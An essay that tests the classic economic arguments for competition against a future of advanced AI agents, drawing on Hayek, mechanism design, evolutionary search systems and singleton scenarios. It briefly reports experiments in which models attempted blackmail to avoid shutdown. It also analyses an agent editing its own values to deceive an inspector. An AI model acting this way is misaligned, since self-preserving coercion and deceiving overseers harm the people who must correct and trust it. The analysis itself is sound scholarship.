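# Do the arguments for competition still hold when the competitors are advanced AI agents?

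## The question, and how AI agents differ from human competitors

Competition is rivalry for something that the rivals cannot all have, or cannot all have in the amounts they want. Economists and political theorists have mostly defended it, arguing that it puts scattered knowledge to use, drives invention, removes errors, tests ideas, moves goods to the people who value them and keeps power divided.

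These defences rest on the facts that people have limited minds, die, are roughly equal in strength, and need one another. None of this has to be true of an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision, including by buying, selling and negotiating. So it is an open question which of the defences still hold for advanced AI agents, and the answer bears on whether a future with many AI powers is better than one with a single AI power.

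### Kinds of competition

In market competition, firms act independently to win trade. More than one firm can survive, as Econlib, an online economics library, points out. In political competition, parties, factions or states seek office, authority or territory. In intellectual competition, advocates of rival claims use evidence and argument against each other. In evolutionary competition, organisms, or anything else that reproduces with variation, draw on the same limited resources, and some leave more descendants than others.

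The Encyclopedia.com entry *Competition* describes a distinction in biology between interference, where organisms fight each other directly for a resource, and exploitation, where they compete by using it up. Defenders of human competition nearly always have in mind rivals who outdo one another, and almost nobody defends burning down a rival's shop. Courts and police keep most human rivals from attacking each other in this way, and AI agents would need a similar restraint.

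### Many powers or one

A multipolar future is a long-term outcome in which several independent powers, human or AI, shape events and none can overrule all the others. Its opposite is a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

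The word "singleton" covers more than dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another. A singleton may also contain a lot of competition, as a liberal state does, but it has no rival at the highest level.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge called the two outcomes "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism" in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025 (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a person can). In the first, one AI improves itself until it holds all the power, and in the second, many AIs, perhaps trillions, compete in some sort of equilibrium. Millidge also distinguished being "more powerful than anybody" from being "more powerful than everybody". If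 an AI could defeat any single rival, but not a coalition of them, the world would still be multipolar. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who have modelled which outcome is more likely, count only superintelligent AIs as poles. The broader definition also counts states and companies, which are the only powers that exist at the end of 2026.

### What sets AI agents apart

Advanced AI agents differ from human competitors in seven ways. Most of these differences already exist in rough form, but people who argue about the long run usually assume much more complete versions.

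Copying an AI agent means running more instances of it, with the same abilities and initially the same aims. This is already routine. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Kimi K2.5, a commercial model whose maker advertises swarms of up to 100 sub-agents. Copying a whole workforce is still a projection. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company with a million copies of its best engineers, including their tacit knowledge (know-how they can use but can't easily write down), and with copies of the chief executive in place of 30,000 middle managers. Patel was only 25% sure that this picture was roughly right. Copies would also cost money to run, since each needs chips and electricity, and compute would replace talent as the scarce resource.

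How many competitors a thousand copies amount to is a separate matter, and the technology does not settle it. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated sixteen route-planning agents and sixteen exact copies of their planning skill, with 64 paid tasks competing for four slots of computing time. They ran the same scenario under different rules:

- Each copy was a new supplier, which owned its skill and collected its own pay.
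- Each copy was licensed capacity. The original owner kept the skill and the right to payment, while a temporary worker with no account did each task and disappeared.
- Each copy was a successor to the original, sharing the duties of its "lineage" but inheriting none of its money.

The agents took the same paths and finished at the same times in every run, but the first and third sets of rules produced 40 economic participants and the second produced 24, along with 64 short-lived workers. Every task succeeded, so the simulation can't show which rules would work best when something goes wrong. It does show that a thousand copies could be a thousand rivals or one large firm, depending on what the law recognises.

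Merging is the joining of two or more agents into one that pursues a combined set of aims. Engineers already do this in a limited way by combining the weights of several models (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) or pooling the models' outputs. Mergers that settle differences between agents with different owners and goals are still hypothetical. They would be difficult for economists to analyse. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) traces the difficulty to standard welfare theory, which starts from a given set of agents. Copying, merging and splitting change which agents are in that set as the economy runs.

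A developer can also edit an agent's values, though only crudely, through further training or written instructions. No employer can edit a worker's values this way. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its initial training, later training by reward, instructions from developers and users, and accumulated memories, which no human fully controls or observes. They also point to experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown without being asked to. Agents that can precisely rewrite their own values, perhaps to become more trustworthy partners, remain hypothetical.

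A model's weights are a file that does not age, so an AI agent could in principle run for centuries. In practice most agents are short-lived, since an instance may exist for only one task and developers replace whole models every year or two. There is not yet an AI that holds property, remembers every dealing it has had and plans for the next century.

A more familiar difference is that agents read and write faster than people and do not sleep. Early in 2026, Arbel and colleagues cited agents completing software tasks that take an expert nearly five hours. By the end of the year, agents often finished work that would take a skilled person a day or more. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) projects that cycles of employment and unemployment, which last years among people, could pass much more quickly among agents. The speed of light limits how fast very large minds can think. Millidge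 estimated that a mind the size of the Earth would think at roughly human speed, and a mind spread around a star might have one thought every few minutes.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can record every number it computes, which no one can do with a brain. But interpretability, the field that studies what those numbers mean, can so far explain only part of what happens inside a large model. Millidge considers a future in which AIs read one another so well that deception becomes nearly impossible. They would need access to one another's weights as well as the ability to interpret them. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models private, so an agent in a negotiation may be as hard to read as any human stranger.

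The last feature is deliberate self-improvement, where change has been fastest so far. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's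 Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

All of this is AI helping people to improve AI. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a better than 60% chance that AI will be able to do this work without people by the end of 2028.

### Three questions for every argument

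Gurney and Morstatter observe that every theory of economic organisation has been fitted to a single case, human society. Its institutions suit agents whose minds are private, who have to learn skills because they cannot copy them, and who each persist as one person. The same goes for the arguments in favour of competition. A fair test of any of them asks three things:

1. Which mechanism produces the benefit?
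2. Which human limit does that mechanism rely on?
3. Can something else do the same work once that limit is gone?

A conclusion can still hold on other grounds after an argument for it loses a premise, so the second question doesn't settle the matter. Gurney and Morstatter allow for this in their own field. If a careful search for new institutions kept leading back to the familiar ones, they say, that would suggest that markets and firms exist for reasons deeper than human limits.

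Suppose a town has two bakeries, and its people eat better and cheaper bread than people in the next town, which has one. The better bread comes from comparison. One baker tries a longer rise, the other adds rye, and the queues show which loaf people prefer. It takes a second baker to try the other loaf because a human baker can do only so much and usually has a firm opinion about how to make bread. Now suppose copies of a single AI agent run both bakeries for one owner. The agent can bake rye in one and the slow-risen loaf in the other, and compare sales within the week. As long as the owner cares about the result, the loaves can still be compared without the two bakeries being rivals.

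Competition keeps bread prices low because a customer can cross the street to a baker who gains by undercutting. This requires two bakers with separate finances, neither of whom knows the other's intentions well enough to trust an agreement on prices. Two copies working for the same owner gain nothing by undercutting each other, so something else has to keep the price down, such as a supermarket on the edge of town or the threat of a third bakery. The conclusion about price for these two shops is therefore the opposite of the conclusion about quality.

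### Who the competitors work for

The answers also vary with the setting. In the nearest one, AI delegates compete on behalf of human principals, the people or bodies whose interests the agents are supposed to serve. In a small example, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them along the way. In parallel runs, the company secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. These were volunteers in a friendly office market, so the result may not generalize far, but it casts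 some doubt on the ordinary assumption that people can tell when they are getting a worse deal.

Retailers and consumers are more cautious. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) describes retailers as split over AI shopping agents, with Amazon blocking outside agents. Sandle's *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (2026) reports that European consumers seem happy to take an AI's advice, but that most are not ready to let an agent control their money.

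In a second setting, humans share an economy with independent AIs that hold resources and pursue their own goals. Arbel and colleagues come closest to a blueprint for this. They propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AIs run, which could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. People would then compete directly with agents that can work in many places at once. A human freelancer with an excellent reputation only has time for some of the available work, but *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* warns that a single AI agent with the same reputation could take every job on offer, leaving its rivals no chance to improve.

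In the remaining setting, which is entirely a projection, AIs deal only with one another, and humans are neither customers nor principals. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), describe a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which, in every stable equilibrium, all economic activity consists of AI producing more AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Competition in such an economy might be inventive, and efficient by the standards of its participants, but people would still need some further reason to want it.

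## Dispersed knowledge and the case for prices

The best-known economic argument for competition is about knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that economists tend to begin with a complete list of what people want, what resources exist and what anyone knows how to make from them. With that list in hand, finding the best plan is a matter of logic. But nobody has the list, and Hayek argued that nobody ever could. The argument has five premises:

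1. Much useful knowledge is local. A shipper knows which steamers are about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses have just come up for sale. Scientific experts don't know these things.
2. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change.
3. Much of it can't go into a report. Statistics lump together goods that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Some of it is tacit, like a cook's feel for dough.
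4. No single mind could hold all of it.
5. People on the spot need to know very little about the rest of the economy, and they can learn it from prices.

Hayek illustrated the last premise with tin. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, which gives everyone who uses tin a reason to use less of it. Makers of substitutes get more orders, and the price of their materials rises too. Hardly any of these people know, or need to know, whether the cause was a closed mine or a new use.

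In "The Use of Knowledge in Society," Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions, and he used "competition" to mean planning by many separate people. But he conceded that even one mind with all the data for a small economy would have to give every scarce resource a number reflecting its worth in other uses, or else rework the whole plan at every change. A central planner would therefore need something like prices too, so an argument for prices is not automatically an argument for competition.

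### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek's essay came late in a dispute about whether a socialist economy could work out what to produce. Ludwig von Mises started the dispute in 1920 by arguing that if the state owns all the mines, mills and railways, nobody buys or sells locomotives, so they have no market price. The state then can't tell whether its steel would do more good in locomotives or in bridges. In 1936 Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and cutting the price of anything that piled up. Abba Lerner sided with Lange. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, writes that Lange and Lerner thought planners could even do better than markets, by correcting market failures.

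Lange's procedure is an algorithm, and a computer could run it much faster than a ministry. But Hayek objected that Lange's side took for granted facts that somebody would have to find out before running the procedure.

Neither side could prove its case with the economics of the time. Myerson (2007) notes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* that economists could use price theory to show that free markets allocate goods efficiently under some conditions, but not that a command economy must do worse.

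Later theorists proved part of Hayek's claim. In a market with r goods, a consumer needs to announce only the amounts she wants to trade and to know only the relative prices. Each of these is a set of r − 1 numbers, because the last number follows from the others. An outcome is Pareto efficient if there is no way to make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. According to the results that Maskin summarises, any system that always reaches a Pareto efficient outcome needs at least as many numbers as a market, and any non-market system that also leaves everyone at least as well off as they started needs more.

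The proofs assume that trades don't affect outsiders, so they don't cover pollution or public goods. They also count messages without considering how hard each one is to produce. People would find it exhausting to describe their wishes for even a hundred products, so a system that runs on a few numbers is very valuable to them. The theorem still holds for AI agents, but it matters less because an agent could send a description with a million entries in seconds.

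### When knowledge can move to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's conclusion when AI weakens its premises. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. The parties first agree on who will own each café's physical assets, such as its ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce something and divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined.

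Ownership matters because of what a manager could earn if she fell out with headquarters. If she owns the ovens, she could still run a café alone, and the formula counts this fallback in her favour. She therefore gains more from her own effort. Two numbers determine whether that is worth more than central coordination:

- **λ**, the coordination multiplier, is at least 1. It is the factor by which extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés' assets together.
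- **α**, local autonomy, lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the value of her extra effort that a manager could realise alone, compared with working with headquarters and the same assets.

Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café's ovens. In the Shapley average, this pairing has a weight of 1/6, and the manager working alone has a weight of 1/2. If headquarters owns everything, the pairing is worth λ times as much but the fallback disappears, so the manager's incentive includes λv/6. If she owns her ovens, it includes v/6 + αv/2. The rest of the formula is the same in both cases. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or

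λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the assets, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. With α at 0.4, a multiplier above 2.2 satisfies the condition. Central ownership may still produce more when the condition fails.

The model so far leaves out Hayek's local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add it as a second asset. Only the local manager can hold it, and her café's ovens are useless without it. Headquarters now gains nothing by owning both sets of ovens. When it works with the first manager alone, it can't use the second café's ovens because it lacks the second manager's knowledge, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Central ownership still removes the fallback, so the managers should own the ovens, however valuable coordination might have been.

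AI reverses this result if it makes the knowledge transferable. Sales records, sensor readings and transcripts of expert workers capture as data what someone once had to be there to know. Once headquarters can acquire a manager's knowledge along with the ovens, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Suppose there are N managers, and headquarters can process only K of their cafés in each round of decisions. Under central ownership, all N managers lose their fallback but only K cafés gain from coordination. If the managers are alike, the sufficient condition becomes

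λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.4, the bracket comes to about 1.41. If headquarters can process information from ten cafés, the multiplier has to exceed 14.1, which is hard to imagine. If it can process information from all 100, the threshold falls to 1.41, even though the cafés are the same.

These thresholds indicate the direction of the effect more than its size, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ for any real firm. The model also assumes that λ is the same whether headquarters coordinates two cafés or two hundred. And it covers who should own what within a firm, which is quite different from planning an economy.

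### Evidence from retailing

The early evidence comes mostly from American shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to decide when each store should mix dough, which kinds to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its Retail Link system was generating restocking orders for each store. Central staff, rather than store managers, chose what each shop would sell. The four-firm concentration ratio in US retailing rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research finding that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

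This evidence fits the model but isn't enough to support the larger conclusion. Both systems are much older than modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. Market share is also weak evidence of who makes the decisions inside a company, and chains can grow for other reasons, such as their buying power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's only example with a language model in charge, a small online shop in Anthropic's Project Vend, failed to make a profit in 2025, though that language model is now far out of date.

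Besides, Walmart plans within a market. It buys from manufacturers who have rivals, and it can see what other shops charge, whereas a planner in charge of the whole economy would have no outside suppliers. Hayek had already made a similar point about large factories, which run smoothly partly because they can buy roof tiles and stationery from outside whenever they need them.

### Local decisions without local rivals

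Knowledge could also flow the other way, from the center to local businesses. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, Goldfarb points out that much of a franchise's tacit skill, in areas such as marketing or supply chains, sits at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. The owner of a single restaurant who can use AI to forecast demand and manage stock might not need the chain.

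In the model, this raises α. If α went from 0.4 to 0.9 in the chain of 100 cafés, with headquarters able to process them all, the threshold would rise from 1.41 to 1.92. That helps the local owner, though much less than the increase in K helped headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can move outwards, but expect the centre to win anyway where coordination matters a lot. Much depends on whether small owners can get models as good as those of large firms. Goldfarb expects that they can if several AI developers continue to compete.

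Distance is another reason for local decisions. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act on its own, and trading programs benefit from being close to an exchange. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list such delays among the reasons for local decisions that would remain even if AI made every decision. But a rover that steers itself doesn't compete with mission control, since both work for the same owner towards the same goal. Delay alone can justify spreading decisions out, but not separate owners or prices.

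The economy might also become more complicated as fast as the machines that plan it become more capable. Each AI agent is one more thing to keep track of, and each can do things nobody has planned for. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. In their formula, the threshold depends on the ratio of N to K, so if AI raises headquarters' capacity from 10 to 100 but the number of things to coordinate rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold stays at about 14. Nobody knows whether capacity or the number of things to coordinate would grow faster.

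Even a planner with complete data would have to compute a plan. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, estimates how long this might take. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. Even a thousand places would mean 12 billion variables. With the methods Shalizi considered, computing time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. A computer that could plan for 12 million variables in one second, a generous assumption in 2012, would need about a thousand years for 12 billion.

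Computing an approximate plan takes almost as long as computing an exact one. Computing only the prices and leaving the rest to firms doesn't help either, because as far as Shalizi knew, finding the right prices is as hard as finding the plan. The problem is harder still where costs per item fall as production grows, as they do for airlines and software, because no general method solves such problems efficiently.

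The thousand-year estimate depends heavily on the exponent, however. If the work grew only as the square of the number of variables, the same plan would take about twelve days. Researchers have also found faster methods since 2012.

The argument also supports dividing up the work of planning, which is a narrower conclusion than a case for competition. One way to save time is to split the plan among many processors that ignore most of what the others are doing. Shalizi observes that each processor would then be very much like a firm, but adds that the state could own all of them. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) similarly distinguishes information, which is nearly always spread among many people, from computation, which may be central or distributed. In a sealed-bid auction, for instance, the bidders hold the information and one auctioneer works out the result.

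Simulations have not settled whether a central planner or a market works better. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner had a lower welfare loss in every test world, averaging about 0.10 in the main set, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. But the paper explains that the design favoured the planner. The planner, unlike the firms, could use the table of which industries supply which. About 40% of sectors in a typical world had no firm, and the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

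A planner also needs a goal before it can compute anything, so someone has to decide how many towels are worth one coat. That depends on what people want, which may not be recorded anywhere. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, which makes the case for computerised planning, sets aside the question of how the authorities arrive at their targets. In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that Hayek was concerned with how markets create information as well as how they use it, and that even an all-powerful language model couldn't deal with this kind of knowledge. No database contains what a customer would pay for a product that nobody has offered, and the customer may not know either.

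That is a good objection to a planner who only reads databases, but a weaker one to a planner who experiments, as the single owner of the two bakeries could. Whether rivals would search better than a single owner is a question about competition as a means of discovery.

A central system might also deplete the knowledge it relies on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everybody knows. Good advice from AI agents reduces that effort, and under some conditions the shared stock of knowledge collapses. This danger lasts as long as the system relies on human learners.

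Finally, no contract can list everything that might happen, even if machines write it, so somebody must have the right to decide in unexpected situations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that AI agents may need such rights for the same reason as people do. Whether the agents would need separate owners depends on their aims. Local ownership helps in the café model only because a manager tries harder when she keeps more of the proceeds. If AI agents with exactly the aims of headquarters ran the cafés, they wouldn't need that reward, and central ownership wouldn't reduce effort. If they were independent, or worked for different people, ownership would matter as much as before.

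### Ignorance and concealment

A planner may lack a fact because nobody could pass it on, or because the person who knows it prefers to hide it. Better records and faster computers help in the first case but do little to stop people hiding what they know. Shalizi remarks that people will lie to planners about their resources and capacities. In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz built a new theory around this problem. He called a plan "incentive compatible" if honesty and obedience are each person's best policy as long as everyone else is honest and obedient too.

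Myerson gives an example with one seller, one buyer and one object. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller, and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. A sale would benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A trustworthy mediator confidentially asks each for their value and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between the two values.

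If the buyer is honest, an honest seller whose value is $0 gets a price of $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. A seller who instead claims a value of $80 makes no sale half the time but gets $90 the other half, for an average of $45, so the seller lies. The buyer has the same temptation, and if an eager seller and an eager buyer both lie, they miss a sale that would have gained them $100 between them.

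The mediator can make honesty as profitable as lying, but only by deliberately blocking some trades that would benefit both sides. When one side reports an eager value and the other a reluctant one, the mediator lets the sale go ahead five times in six, at a price the reluctant side will just accept. A seller whose value is $0 now expects $33.33 from either honesty or lying. Overall, the mediator blocks a mutually beneficial sale one time in twelve.

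Unlimited computing power would not recover those sales, because the mediator has only four cases to consider. By a theorem called the revelation principle, a mediator whose plan makes honesty the best policy can achieve anything that self-interested people can achieve in equilibrium by haggling, bidding or any other arrangement. Changing the institution therefore would not help either, and two people bargaining in a market also lose good trades.

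Markets do better when there are many traders. One buyer among thousands can hardly move the price, so she gains almost nothing by pretending to be reluctant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) notes that a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers make offers, pools traders' private information more efficiently as more of them join. Maskin reports a stronger result by Peter Hammond, that in a very large economy of small traders, any system that is both Pareto efficient and incentive compatible must lead to the same trades as a market. A planner in such an economy could imitate the market, but any other set of trades would be inefficient or give somebody a reason to lie.

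This result requires many independent traders. A thousand copies of one AI agent that work for the same owner are in effect one large trader, and can move the price. But the copies have no reason to hide anything from each other, so their owner could coordinate them by asking, and would need prices only for calculation.

When agents have opposed aims, a planner might try to read their values directly instead of asking for them. A mediator who could read both values in Myerson's example would lose no good trades. This might not require much progress in interpretability, because a planner with an agent's weights could run a copy, make it thousands of offers and record which ones it accepted. The method would work as long as the copy couldn't tell the test from a real negotiation.

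The planner would first need the weights, which companies guard closely, and companies with something to hide have the most reason to refuse access. But a seller whose value really was $80 would be glad to prove it, so the mediator could guess that a seller who refused would accept less.

A more serious difficulty is that a delegate may know only what its principal has told it. If a buyer would pay $100 but expects an inspection, she can tell her agent that her limit is $20. The agent believes her and passes the inspection, because only the buyer is lying and nobody can read her mind. An independent AI has no principal to mislead it, but if it could edit its own values, it could change them before the inspection so that it sincerely refused any price under $80.

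An inspector can also exploit what it learns. A mediator who knows that a buyer would pay $100 can charge her $99. Myerson assumes a trustworthy mediator, and agents would have little reason to let one they couldn't trust inspect them. In another of Myerson's examples, investors need credible political guarantees before they will put capital where a government could seize it. An agent that had spent years learning a trade would want a similar guarantee before letting a planner copy what it knew.

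## Trial and selection or deliberate design as the source of innovation

Hayek (2002) gave another argument for competition in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, the English translation of a 1968 lecture. He said that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused, such as how customers will like a new kind of loaf. Beck, in *Competition As A Discovery Procedure*, a short summary of the lecture, concludes that competition matters only where nobody can predict the outcome. Hayek admitted that this makes the theory hard to test, since a tester would have to know beforehand what there was to discover.

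Two earlier writers had made similar arguments about firms and about creative thought. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, dropped the usual assumption that firms maximise profit, because firms can't see far enough ahead to do so. He treated the economy as a mechanism that selects among the things firms happen to try. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Everyone who gets far will be on that road, even though they chose it by chance. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian* explains that, similarly, the firms that survive are those whose managers came close to maximising profit, by luck or by design.

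The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought also works by "blind variation and selective retention". The thinker produces variants without knowing which will work, and keeps those that do.

A "blind" search can be systematic, as when somebody tries every key on a ring in order without knowing which one fits. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by how likely it was to come to mind, how useful it turns out to be, and how much its inventor already knew about its usefulness. A fully "sighted" idea comes to mind because the inventor knows it will work. Simonton argues that the more sighted an idea is, the less creative it can be.

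One objection to trial and selection as the source of innovation is that inventors look ahead. Engineers, for example, work out whether a bridge will stand before they build it. Campbell replied that such foresight comes from earlier blind trials and fails beyond what people already know. Gabora (2013) also objects that when Picasso was sketching *Guernica*, each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed under a common test.

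The number of blind trials a search needs depends largely on feedback. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 30 tries are enough. An AI agent that learns more from each failure therefore needs fewer trials, though still some.

The argument so far does not require rivals. In a 1973 essay quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), Hayek wrote that competition brings steady improvement only when people can try "a great many different ways of doing things". This supports variety, which can exist without rivals. Campbell described both variation and selection as happening within one person's mind, and a single owner with many AI agents could also supply both, as with the two bakeries.

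### Evolution inside one company

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a working example. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system that keeps a population of computer programs, each a possible solution to some problem. The search goes like this:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate a score.
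2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model "mutates" them by proposing changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs. The best go back into the population, and the system returns to the second step.

If the system kept only the highest scorers, the population would soon consist of near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to a method of computing on encrypted data, mentions two remedies. One is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each group, so a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to be kept. Both methods deliberately preserve variety without involving a second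 owner.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists more practical uses, including data-centre scheduling and circuit design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks, and beat two other open systems on six of nine problems with equal budgets. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites newer systems such as EvoX, which also evolves its search method.

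The search is only partly blind. A language model makes educated guesses, so these systems need far fewer trials than they would with random changes. They still need an evaluator because some of the guesses are wrong.

People still have to supply the evaluator, and this can be the hardest part. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A bakery can judge its products by how many customers queue for them, but a company that tests and selects new products internally has to estimate that demand, or sell the products to find out.

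### Four thousand problems and one prompt

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 looks much more like deliberate design. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published solutions or progress on 372 (about 9%). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one AI agent, without a population of programs or islands.

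*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's results on 372 math problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying cases until one worked. Most of the rest were general proofs.

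However, a single prompt can involve many trials, because a model can take up and abandon many approaches before it writes its answer. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure, including whether the model made repeated attempts. Other projects have openly used many attempts. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a proof produced by prompting the model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

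Trial and selection also took place across the whole list, since OpenAI published no results for more than 3,600 of the problems. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result with failures included was nearly eleven times higher, or about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for an open problem in mathematics. When trials cost this little, one owner can afford the many failures that an economy of human inventors would spread over thousands of people.

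Mathematics suits this approach because a proof is right or wrong regardless of whether anyone wants it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected that people who understood the new ideas would find some. The release shows that one company can generate and select ideas on a large scale, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google for customers and investors, so a company without competitors might not have done the same.

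### What a rival adds

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason why an established firm might not develop a better product. Suppose a firm earns $60 million a year from a product, and a better version would earn $100 million but end sales of the old one. The firm would gain only $40 million a year from the new version, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. If development costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer will develop it.

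This argument, now known as the replacement effect, doesn't rely on any human limit. An AI agent that ran the firm for profit would do the same subtraction, and so would a thousand copies of it. The result changes if the firm expects a newcomer to launch the better version anyway. The firm will then lose the $60 million whatever it does, so it gains the full $100 million by launching first. The established firm is slow because its position is secure, and a singleton's position is the most secure of all.

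But the effect depends on what the owner wants. A singleton that cared about customers rather than profit would weigh their benefit against the cost of development, and lost sales of the old product would hardly matter. Rivalry can also produce too much innovation. The newcomer takes $60 million of its $100 million profit from the established firm, so the new product adds only $40 million to total profits. Because it costs $50 million, it is worth developing only if customers gain more than $10 million a year from it.

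Rivals may also help end projects that have gone wrong. Suppose a laboratory has spent $100 million on a project that needs another $60 million and will then bring in $80 million. The project loses $80 million overall, but the first $100 million is already gone, so the laboratory does better by finishing. If people who propose projects know that the laboratory will always rescue them, they have less reason to propose only good ones. The economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint" when he saw it in socialist firms that the state never allowed to fail. A rival can harden the constraint by launching something better, which might reduce the project's revenue from $80 million to $30 million, less than the $60 million needed to finish it, and so make it worth stopping.

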